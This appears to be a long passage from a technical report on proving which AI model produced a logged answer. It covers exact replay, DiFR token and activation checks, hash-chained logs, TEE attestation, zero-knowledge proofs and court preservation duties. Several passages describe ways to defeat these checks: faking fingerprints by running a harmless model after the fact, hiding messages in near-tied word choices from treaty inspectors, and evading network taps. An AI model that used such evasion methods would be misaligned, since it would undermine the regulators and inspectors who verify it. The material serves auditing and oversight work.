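Batch-invariant kernels make exact replay easier but slow the service down. In Thinking Machines Lab's first version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, and an improved attention kernel cut that to 42. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program. The slowdown can be much greater with larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the throughput of vLLM, another common serving program, by up to 74%.

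Deterministic inference now causes much less slowdown. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how long two models took to produce each token on four processors. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard settings, while Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps most of the speed by fixing the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. The operator chooses those values before launch, and a log would have to include them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, also describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as minimal. If these results hold for other services, slowdown is no longer a strong reason to refuse.

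Gond and colleagues reduce the overhead by guaranteeing repeatability only for requests that need it. Their system generates tokens quickly, rechecks them in groups of fixed size, and rolls back if the recheck gives different tokens. That suits a company testing its own software, but nobody knows in advance which conversations will end up in a dispute.

A setting labelled "deterministic" doesn't always make replay exact. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang and vLLM in their deterministic modes, each with two attention kernels. They varied the batch size, the way the server split up long prompts, and whether the model processed an answer in one pass or token by token. Three of the four set-ups passed every test on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. On a smaller Gemma model, all four failed at least some comparisons of every kind. Their own engine, also called Vosti, passed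 all 5,488 of its comparisons but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. A firm that plans to rely on exact replay should therefore test it on its own model before launch.

Cankaya instead proposes leaving the service running at full speed, logging the batch sizes, and recreating the same conditions later. The expert may not need the same processors, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary computer. In a test on the attention layers of a small Qwen model, it correctly predicted all 71 million values checked. This could help if a case reaches court after the firm has scrapped its hardware. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, and Cankaya says most frontier models are of this type.

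### Checking a logged answer token by token

If exact replay isn't possible, an expert has to decide whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this. The first, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), needs only the logged tokens and the seed.

The method relies on the way many serving programs make random choices. The model gives every possible next token a score. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, multiplies that number by the temperature and adds the result to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can generate the same random numbers, so two runs of the same model with the same seed should nearly always pick the same token, even at a high temperature.

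To check an answer, the expert:

1. runs the logged prompt and answer through the reference copy in one pass, which gives the scores at every position
2. generates the random numbers again from the logged seed and adds them to the scores
3. finds the token with the highest total at each position
4. subtracts the logged token's total from that highest total, which gives a gap of zero if they are the same token
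5. caps any very large gaps, averages them all, and compares the average with those from honest runs

Suppose a user asked the March chatbot for a working attack, and its answer began with "Sure". The model was sampling from three words at a temperature of 1.

| Word | Random number | Score in the March model | Total | Score in the 16-bit file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
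| Sure | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Here | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

If the expert replays the conversation on the March model, rounding might change the scores of "Sorry" and "Sure" to 5.02 and 4.19. The totals would be 5.32 and 5.59, so "Sure" would still win and the gap would be zero. The 16-bit file without the adapter would pick "Sorry", with a gap of 6.4 − 5.0 = 1.4. If two words almost tied, rounding could change the winner, but the gap would be tiny. This is why the method measures gaps instead of just counting mismatches.

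A gap of 1.4 is suspicious but not conclusive. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of an eight-billion-weight Llama model, about one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.15. With a 4-bit copy, about one in a hundred had a gap above 1. A long answer from an honest run could therefore contain a large gap by chance, so the expert has to look at many tokens.

*DiFR* reports in its abstract that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That is a couple of hundred words, so a single disputed conversation could be long enough. The results are weaker when false alarms must be rare, as they should be when a detection leads to an accusation. The table shows both measures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. It also covers Activation-DiFR, the second method, and a subtler change in which the server stores its cached values in 8 bits.

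| Method | Tokens checked | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, AUC with false alarms under 1% | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC with false alarms under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
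| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Changing the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect on this model, and Token-DiFR reached an AUC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. For the regulator, the bigger limitation is that Karvonen and colleagues did not test an adapter. An adapter might make no difference to a conversation about cooking. It should be easier to detect in the disputed conversations, because if it caused the forbidden answers, a model without it would have produced different words.

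The firm also has to fix the seed before the model answers. Otherwise it could generate a short answer with one model and then try seeds until another model appeared to have produced it. This search quickly becomes impractical as the answer gets longer, because a wrong seed usually produces a mismatch within a few dozen tokens. Letting the user choose the seed prevents the problem, and vLLM already accepts a seed with each request.

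If nobody logged the seed, the expert can still measure how likely the reference copy is to produce the logged tokens. Detecting some changes this way, including quantisation, takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens, and a dishonest provider can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature. Services that use a small draft model to propose tokens also have to log, for each token, whether the main model accepted the proposal, replaced it, or added a token of its own.

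A large average gap doesn't prove that the weights differ. Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five public services for the same Llama model and found large gaps for three. Two of those three used an older template for arranging the conversation and an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. An expert could have ruled out this cause if the log had included the exact input tokens.

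### Fingerprints of activations

Token-DiFR needs many tokens to tell two models apart because different models often produce the same token. Their activations differ even when the tokens match, so Activation-DiFR compares those. Storing the activations in full would take too much space, so the method compresses them into an activation fingerprint.

The provider multiplies a token's activations *a*, a list of *D* values, by a matrix *P* with only *k* rows. The result is the fingerprint *f* = *Pa*, a list of *k* numbers. A second seed determines the random entries of *P*, so the expert can recreate the matrix. The expert replays the conversation, computes a fingerprint in the same way, and measures the distance between the two fingerprints.

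Suppose *a* is (2, −1, 0, 3), and *P* has the rows (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The fingerprint is (−1, 0). If the replay gives activations of (2.1, −1, 0.1, 3), its fingerprint is (−1, 0.1), which is 0.1 from the original fingerprint. The full activations are 0.14 apart. A random projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(*k*/*D*), here √(2/4) or 0.71, so the fingerprints preserve most of the information about the distance between the activations.

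With 4-bit weights, two tokens were enough for an AUC above 0.999. Detecting an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to store an average of 0.28 bytes per token if the expert used the same type of processor, and 7.25 bytes if the expert used a newer one. The average can be below one byte because the provider fingerprints only some tokens.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, packed into a polynomial to save space. Karvonen and colleagues write that its single acceptance threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantisation. When they fitted a new threshold to each case for their own comparison, TOPLOC detected the 8-bit cache too. But it needed 0.56 bytes per token when the processors matched and 32 bytes when they differed.

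If the expert can repeat the calculation exactly, the provider can store an ordinary hash instead. Cankaya suggests hashing the last layer's activations at the last token of a long conversation, because nearly all of the earlier calculation feeds into them. But if two hashes don't match, the expert can't tell whether the cause is a rounding difference or a different model, as they could from the distance between two fingerprints.

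Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, raise a more basic objection. A provider could produce an answer by any means, run the text through the claimed model afterwards, and store the resulting fingerprints, which would pass every check. Such fingerprints therefore prove only that the claimed model can process the text, not that it wrote the text.

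This matters more in a legal dispute than in a commercial one. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money gains nothing by also running the expensive one. But the hypothetical firm would be trying to hide what it had done, so it might be willing to pay to run a harmless model over each conversation as well.

Rinberg and colleagues check the choice of tokens instead. They designed their scheme to catch people smuggling stolen weights out of a data centre inside ordinary answers, but it also works for model identity. An isolated server replays the traffic with the logged seeds and estimates how likely an honest run was to choose each token. They use Token-DiFR for this, plus a variant for software that samples differently. That software draws a random number between 0 and 1, gives each token a slice of that range as wide as its probability,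 and picks the token whose slice contains the number. A harmless model would be very unlikely to choose every word of a long forbidden answer with a seed fixed beforehand. The strongest log would therefore contain both seeds and fingerprints.

### Altered entries and missing requests

Replay can't reveal that the firm deleted the worst conversations before handing over its log. One protection is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the one before:

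*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function and *c*ₙ is the value stored with entry *n*. If someone changes or removes entry 5,000, the stored values no longer match from that point on.

With the chain alone, the firm could still make the change and recompute every later value in a few minutes. To prevent this, the firm can send the latest value to an outside party every hour, much as it would timestamp a manifest. Each value commits the firm to everything logged so far, so if it deleted a March conversation in May, the recomputed chain would no longer match the values it had sent in March. The firm could still alter entries made since it last sent a value, so shorter intervals are safer. A dishonest firm might also keep two chains and send their values to different recipients, so the regulator should name a single recipient in advance.

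None of this helps if the firm never logged the request. The regulator can first check that each of its own transcripts appears in the log. The service could also give every user a signed receipt containing the hash of their log entry. A user with a valid receipt for a missing entry could then prove that the log was incomplete.

As a broader check, someone independent of the firm could record the traffic entering and leaving the servers. They could count the requests and compare the total with the log. Most traffic is encrypted, so comparing the content too would require the keys or a recording point inside the firm's network. Cankaya notes growing interest in network taps of this kind, but warns that an operator could still hide messages inside ordinary-looking answers. A tap would also not capture traffic to a model that the firm ran on other machines.

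### Proposals for verifying agreements between states

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed exact replay for hypothetical treaties in which rival countries agree to restrain AI development. The paper builds on earlier reports by RAND, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the institute itself. Cankaya assumes that a country will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Each country logs what its AI computers do, and an inspector later picks some of the records and repeats the calculations.

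If the inspector accepts approximate matches, a dishonest operator can hide activity within the margin of error. The operator could encode a message by choosing between words with nearly equal probabilities, or run modified software that does extra work. Exact replay removes this margin because any difference counts as a mismatch.

It can also expose requests that the country left out of the log. If the log shows eight requests running together but the rounding matches a batch of nine, one request is missing. This check isn't always reliable, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results. Inspectors also face a trade-off, because batch-invariant kernels make replay easiest but would remove this evidence altogether. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on batch size.

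The calculations would require only modest hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 conversations a day would take about three server processors for the basic arithmetic, and at least ten times as many to imitate the rounding. Getting access to the weights is likely to be harder, since the inspector needs the exact weights and few countries would hand their best model to a rival. The experiments also covered running models but not training them, which an agreement to restrain development would presumably need to cover. Inspectors also can't use logs to find a data centre that a country has kept secret.

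### What an interpretability analyst can recover

If the hypothetical firm had kept a full log in March, along with its 4-bit weights and adapter, the regulator's expert could replay a disputed conversation with Token-DiFR to check that the model was the right one. The expert could then compute activations at any layer and position, run probes and SAEs that nobody had thought of in March, and test circuits. If the replay differed too much from the log, the expert would know that something was wrong with the weights, the log or the settings before reporting any finding.

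Programs that serve models to the public are built for speed and don't readily expose activations. Cankaya could read only token probabilities through vLLM's public interface, and describes the workarounds as fragile. Analysts often use a research library such as Hugging Face's instead. For two of the three models in *DiFR*, replaying answers from that library made almost no difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it produced an average gap of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from 4-bit weights. An analyst could therefore reject the right model because of the research software. The safer course is to replay the conversation in the original serving software first, then measure how much the research library changes the results.

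How closely the replayed activations need to match the originals depends on the finding. Cankaya saw differences of 1% to 5% in a model's activations between two versions of Nvidia's software, with the same weights and type of processor. Suppose a list of 4,096 activations has a length of 100 (the square root of the sum of the squares) and the replay is 5% off, so the error has a length of 5. An error in a random direction typically changes the score of a probe with a direction of length 1 by about 5/√4,096, or 0.08, but an error along the probe's direction changes it by 5. A fixed limit of 5% could therefore be far too strict for one finding and too loose for another.

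It is better to measure how rounding affects the finding itself. The analyst can replay the conversation with the same weights at several batch sizes, and on any processors and software versions that the firm might have used. If the probe's score ranges from 2.27 to 2.35 and the threshold is 1.9, rounding doesn't change the conclusion. If the threshold is 2.3, the analyst can't tell from the replay whether the March score was above or below it. Shire and Kim's probe flagged almost the same share of prompts on two generations of processor, so rounding should mainly affect borderline cases.

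Activations stored in March are better evidence than a replay in such a case, because they include the rounding that occurred. They are also better if the log lacks part of the input or if the firm used one of the unpredictable kernels. If the weights or the adapter are gone, the stored activations may be the only internal evidence left. If the firm was running its own probe in March, the stored scores could show what warnings it had at the time, which no replay can establish.

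Few firms will store every activation. With 4,096 two-byte values per layer and 40 layers, each token takes about 330 kilobytes, and a 500-token answer takes about 160 megabytes. Fingerprints are far smaller, but they can't replace the activations because an analyst can't reconstruct 4,096 values from eight to run a new probe. As a compromise, a firm could store the activations of a few chosen layers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which the provider divides the model into blocks of layers and records the activations entering and leaving each block, with their hashes. A customer can then check one block by recomputing it from the recorded input.

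Stored activations are open to the same objection as fingerprints, because the firm could have computed them by running a harmless model over the conversation. Before relying on them, the expert should check that the firm committed to their hashes in March and, if the weights survive, replay at least some of the conversations. Circuit analysis requires the weights even when the activations were stored.

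## Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

The firm writes its own logs, so an expert who replays them still depends on what the firm chose to record. Two technologies reduce that dependence. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it is running. With a zero-knowledge proof, the firm proves mathematically that certain secret weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. Attestation's overhead is already low enough for everyday services, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for that trust, but producing one usually takes dozens of times as much computation as producing the answer.

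### How a chip identifies what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter what is inside. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers its maker burned into it, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that as long as the secrets stay in the chip, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's maker to fake an attestation report.

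When the TEE starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the serving program. These hashes, called measurements, don't automatically cover the model, because the chip treats a weight file as data. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the chip's report. A verifier can trust that hash because the measurements identify the program that computed it.

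The verifier sends the machine a random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements. The verifier then checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the nonce matches the one it sent, and that every measurement has the expected value. Without the nonce check, the firm could resend an old report. To find the expected values, someone has to build the same software from its source code and hash the result. Otherwise, the verifier knows that the machine is running some fixed program but can't tell which program it is. The graphics processor needs its own report, as *PAL\*M* (2026) explains, because the main processor's measurements don't cover it.

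The attestation report described so far identifies a machine's set-up but doesn't link it to a particular answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how to add that link. The program hashes the input and response together, and the chip includes the hash in a signed report. If the hypothetical firm had done this in March, the regulator could hash each transcript and look up which weights produced it. The same method works for an analysis if the program hashes the weights, the analyst's code, the prompts and the result.

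### What the report leaves out

An attestation report covers only what its designers chose to include, so it omits a separate adapter and the firm's standing instructions unless the serving program adds them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes one signature over the system instructions, the inputs, the model and the output, which would cover most of what the regulator needs.

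Routing is harder to verify because the firm could keep one attested server for inspectors and send most users to ordinary ones. The attested server's reports would all still be correct, and users would notice only if they expected a report with every answer. For services that pass a task between several models, *KNOX* (2026) proposes signing each model call and each handover of a sub-task.

The measurements also describe the software as it was at startup. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) warns that later changes inside the TEE go undetected, and proposes a monitor that watches the program as it runs. Some serving programs can load adapters on request, so an expert should check in the source code whether the program allows this and whether it records the change.

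*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes published attacks that extract secrets from TEEs through physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that AMD has introduced mitigations for some such weaknesses.

### Support and cost on AI chips

Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin processors can all run models in a TEE. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips cannot use the same attestation. Google and Amazon do rent TEEs to customers who bring their own software. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither company offers TEE-protected answers through its main service for hosted models, so customers of those services can't yet get attestation evidence.

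The slowdown comes mostly from encrypting traffic between chips, since the calculations run at full speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Each command to the graphics processor took about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a synthetic test that sent 181 commands per step, the TEE made each step take 2.41 times as long, or 1.04 times as long when the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a group. The loss in training was 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

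An older chip, the H100, did worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that a single H100 produced 17.7% more tokens per second outside the TEE than inside it for one model and 21.1% more for another. Configuration may account for some of that gap.

TEEs can also complicate exact replay. Asad and Grunseid found that the timers some programs use to choose the fastest kernel become unreliable inside a TEE, so logging the kernel's name matters more.

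### Audits inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that would have answered most of the regulator's questions. First, the developer loads the full model into a TEE. The TEE quantises it and signs a report linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller copy, so nobody has to rebuild the copy later. A TEE then runs the auditor's code and data on that copy and signs the hashes of the model, code, data and result. Finally, the public service runs in a TEE that loads only the audited copy and signs a report for each answer.

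The prototype ran a 4-bit Llama model with eight billion weights on Amazon's TEEs, which had no graphics processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a graphics processor, since the TEE itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such reports in court after an accident to show that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

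In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test of this kind on a near-frontier proprietary model. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a TEE on an H100, and an outside group, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, loaded secret test prompts. Neither side saw the other's material.

The arrangement suited cooperating partners, but it would be weaker evidence in a dispute with Google. Some of the code that ran the model stayed secret, so the institute couldn't inspect all of it. The institute knew this and accepted the set-up. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The arrangement was designed for secrecy. An auditor who wanted evidence of the model's identity would also need to find the hash of the tested weights in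 reports from the public service.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short value that hides them but prevents the provider from swapping them later. For each answer, the provider then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and that, with the declared architecture, turn the prompt into that answer. The architecture, prompt, answer and commitment are public, and the weights stay secret.

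Proof systems turn the calculation into a very large set of equations between whole numbers and test them with random values, which saves the verifier the work of repeating the calculation. A simple check on matrix multiplication illustrates the idea. Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *X* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest provider claims that the last number is 51. The verifier picks two random numbers, say (2, 3). Multiplying *X* by them gives (28, 38), and multiplying *W* by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by (2, 3) gives (104, 239) instead, so the claim is false.

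Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. In a real zero-knowledge proof, the verifier never sees the matrices, but the commitment lets it run similar checks on the hidden numbers.

The verifier also has to check that the commitment matches the one the provider announced for that model, a step *NanoZK* (2026) lists explicitly. Otherwise, the proof would show only that some model produced the answer. The regulator would want a commitment that the firm had registered and timestamped before March. A TEE has to sign its report while the model runs, but the firm could generate a zero-knowledge proof for a March answer in June if it still had the weights, the settings and the full conversation.

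A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, which rounding can prevent, so most systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) made such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, and its most probable token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. Such a version is in effect another quantised copy, so a proof about it identifies the deployed model only if the firm served that copy. An honest firm that served the ordinary model might be unable to prove some of its own answers, as Song points out, so a missing proof wouldn't show that the file was the wrong one.

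### How long proofs take

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove an inference by a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but its software ran on ordinary processors and needed a great deal of computation. The table compares zkLLM with three systems from November 2026 to show how the field has progressed.

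| System | Model | Proving time | What a proof covers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | one inference | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | about 111 tokens per second | by default, the token that follows a 1,024-token passage | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | a whole reply | no |
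| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3,878 seconds for 152 tokens | a random sample of the calculation | yes |

FlashProve comes from Anthropic and its academic partners. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which helps explain the speed. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text. By default, FlashProve checks whether the token in the reply is the model's most probable next token. This check doesn't cover replies sampled at random, as most chatbots' replies are.

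Sable covers random sampling if the seed is part of the statement being proved. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. But each proof leaks a little information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. That rules out proving every answer from a secret model, but the leak may be acceptable for the few conversations in a dispute.

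Song's system records the service's real calculations instead of using the whole-number copy. It commits to the hidden instructions, number formats and sampling rule as well as the weights, and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within rounding. When Song quantised the small Qwen model's weights to 4 bits, 68% of the calculation, weighted by the work required, fell outside the tolerance. Under the default settings, though, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

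### Lighter commitments

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) saves time by checking only part of the calculation. The provider commits to the activations from every block of the model, and the verifier then picks some layers to check. For each value the verifier requests, the provider reveals it with a short proof that it belongs to the commitment. The verifier then recomputes the value from the weights and the values that fed into it.

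The commitment treats activations as points on a curve. Suppose three activations are 3, 5 and 7. They lie on *f*(*x*) = 2*x* + 1 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The commitment is a scrambled form of the value of *f* at a secret point. If the secret point is 10, that value is 21. If the second activation is 5, then *f*(*x*) − 5 divides exactly by *x* − 2, and the quotient is 2. The verifier can confirm in scrambled form that 21 − 5 = 2 × (10 − 2). If the provider claims that the activation is 6, the division leaves a remainder and the provider has no valid quotient.

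Someone who knew the secret point could cheat by offering 15/8, because 21 − 6 = 15/8 × 8. The scheme therefore depends on a trusted setup, in which one party, or several together, creates the secret point and then destroys it.

On a 13-billion-weight Llama model, Baser and colleagues' method added 98.6 milliseconds of work for the provider, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM. To gain this speed, they gave up complete correctness. The method detected 96% of attacks overall, and 90% when the provider had switched to 4-bit weights. It can miss a change in an unchecked layer or a change smaller than the tolerance. The verifier also needs the weights. Like activation fingerprints, the commitment doesn't establish which model wrote the text.

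*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree instead, and the verifier doesn't need the weights. Committing to one run of a Llama model with seven billion weights took 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and discloses some of the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* keeps the weights secret by recomputing the selected block inside a TEE. It also recomputes steps of fine-tuning this way, which could help a firm show how it made an adapter.

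### Probe readings and SAE features

No known published work uses a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof to certify a probe reading or an SAE feature. Doing so with a TEE should present no special obstacle, since Schnabl and colleagues' design already runs code that an auditor supplies. The signed report would need to cover the analyst's tools and settings as well as the model. To stop an expert from reporting only the best of many runs, the TEE could send a hash of the plan to an outside log before each run, so that others could see when a plan had no reported result.

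The closest zero-knowledge work treats the model as a closed box. *ExpProof* (2025) proves that an explanation of a secret model's decision came from LIME, a method that makes small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The proof doesn't involve activations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves calculations on 512 tokens with committed weights. This took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

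A probe would add very little computation to a proof of that kind. A probe that reads 4,096 activations takes 4,096 multiplications per score, and one feature of a simple SAE takes about the same. The layers that produce the activations take billions per token, so nearly all the computation would go into proving those layers. *NanoZK* hashes the activations passing between layers and proves each layer separately, which suggests that a proof could stop at the layer the probe reads. The analyst would still have to test the probe on the whole-number copy, as on any other quantised copy.

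### Secrecy, cost and distrust between states

Both methods can keep the weights hidden from the other side. A TEE does this only as long as its hardware stays secure, and it also protects the analyst's prompts and code. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement being proved, but the provider has to know the prompt to prove the answer. That makes TEEs better for a regulator who wants to run a secret test.

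A service that answers millions of people can tolerate a slowdown of a few per cent, but not a fiftyfold increase in computation. If a dispute has narrowed to a few dozen conversations, though, proving them would cost a few dollars at Sable's prices. The greater expense would be serving an exactly defined whole-number model from the start.

Reliance on a chip manufacturer matters most in disputes between states. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so a Chinese inspector might fear that the US government had made one of them certify a false key. An American inspector might worry about what engineers in a Chinese data centre could do to the chips there. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This strengthens the evidence of identity but weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough to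 expose the weights. The weight hashes should match exactly across chips, although rounding may make the analysis results differ slightly.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because each state can check it on its own computers with its own software. Checking a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions verifying limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. The inspectors would still have to trust the cryptography and the code. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only tested the software that implements it.

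## Preserving models and logs, and authenticating them in court

In June, a replay or a zero-knowledge proof can tie an answer from March to the weights that produced it only if someone still has those weights. Which models and logs the hypothetical firm kept, and when it had to start keeping them, may settle the dispute before either side hires an expert.

### When the duty to preserve begins

In US federal courts, a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. This duty can begin before anyone sues and doesn't require a court order. The party then has to suspend its routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

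Suppose the firm replaces its 4-bit copy on the first of each month and a script deletes the old one. If the regulator first wrote on 10 April, the script had already deleted the March copy, and the firm probably broke no duty unless it had earlier reason to expect a dispute. If the regulator wrote on 20 March, the firm should have stopped the script. Telling staff to keep their emails wouldn't stop it, so the regulator's letter should name the served weights, the adapters, the standing instructions and the logs. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises companies to build controls before an order arrives, so that they can pause deletion by user, region or product line.

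### Retention rules and promises

Laws could close this gap by requiring record-keeping before any dispute arises, but most that do so cover documents and logs rather than models. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. The rules come closest to protecting the model itself after a serious incident, when a provider investigating the incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities.

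None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-risk.

American states have narrower rules. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The state's SB 53, which covers frontier AI developers, requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to keep test records for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Negotiated amendments later rewrote much of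 that act. None of these provisions expressly requires a developer to keep old weights.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic voluntarily promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and the models' possible interests, but not litigation. The promise to preserve "weights" may not cover the quantised copies that served users.

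### The order to preserve ChatGPT's output

The largest dispute so far over preserving AI evidence concerns ChatGPT's conversation logs. The *New York Times* and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI was deleting some conversations, for example when users asked it to. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all conversations, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise those that users wanted deleted.

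By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't said that it would preserve the output logs it was due to delete. On 13 May, Wang (2025) directed it in *Order* to preserve and segregate all of these logs, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion. The order covered temporary chats and API answers (LexBlog, *Too Big to Preserve*, 2025).

OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* reports that OpenAI also said compliance would take months of engineering time. Wang told the parties that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), but kept it in place.

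District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving logs would be a biased sample. Suppose users delete 10% of conversations, and infringing text appears in 1% of the deleted ones but only 0.1% of the rest. The true rate is then 0.19%, but the rate in the surviving logs is 0.1%. Surviving logs could also understate how often users ask for help with hacking.

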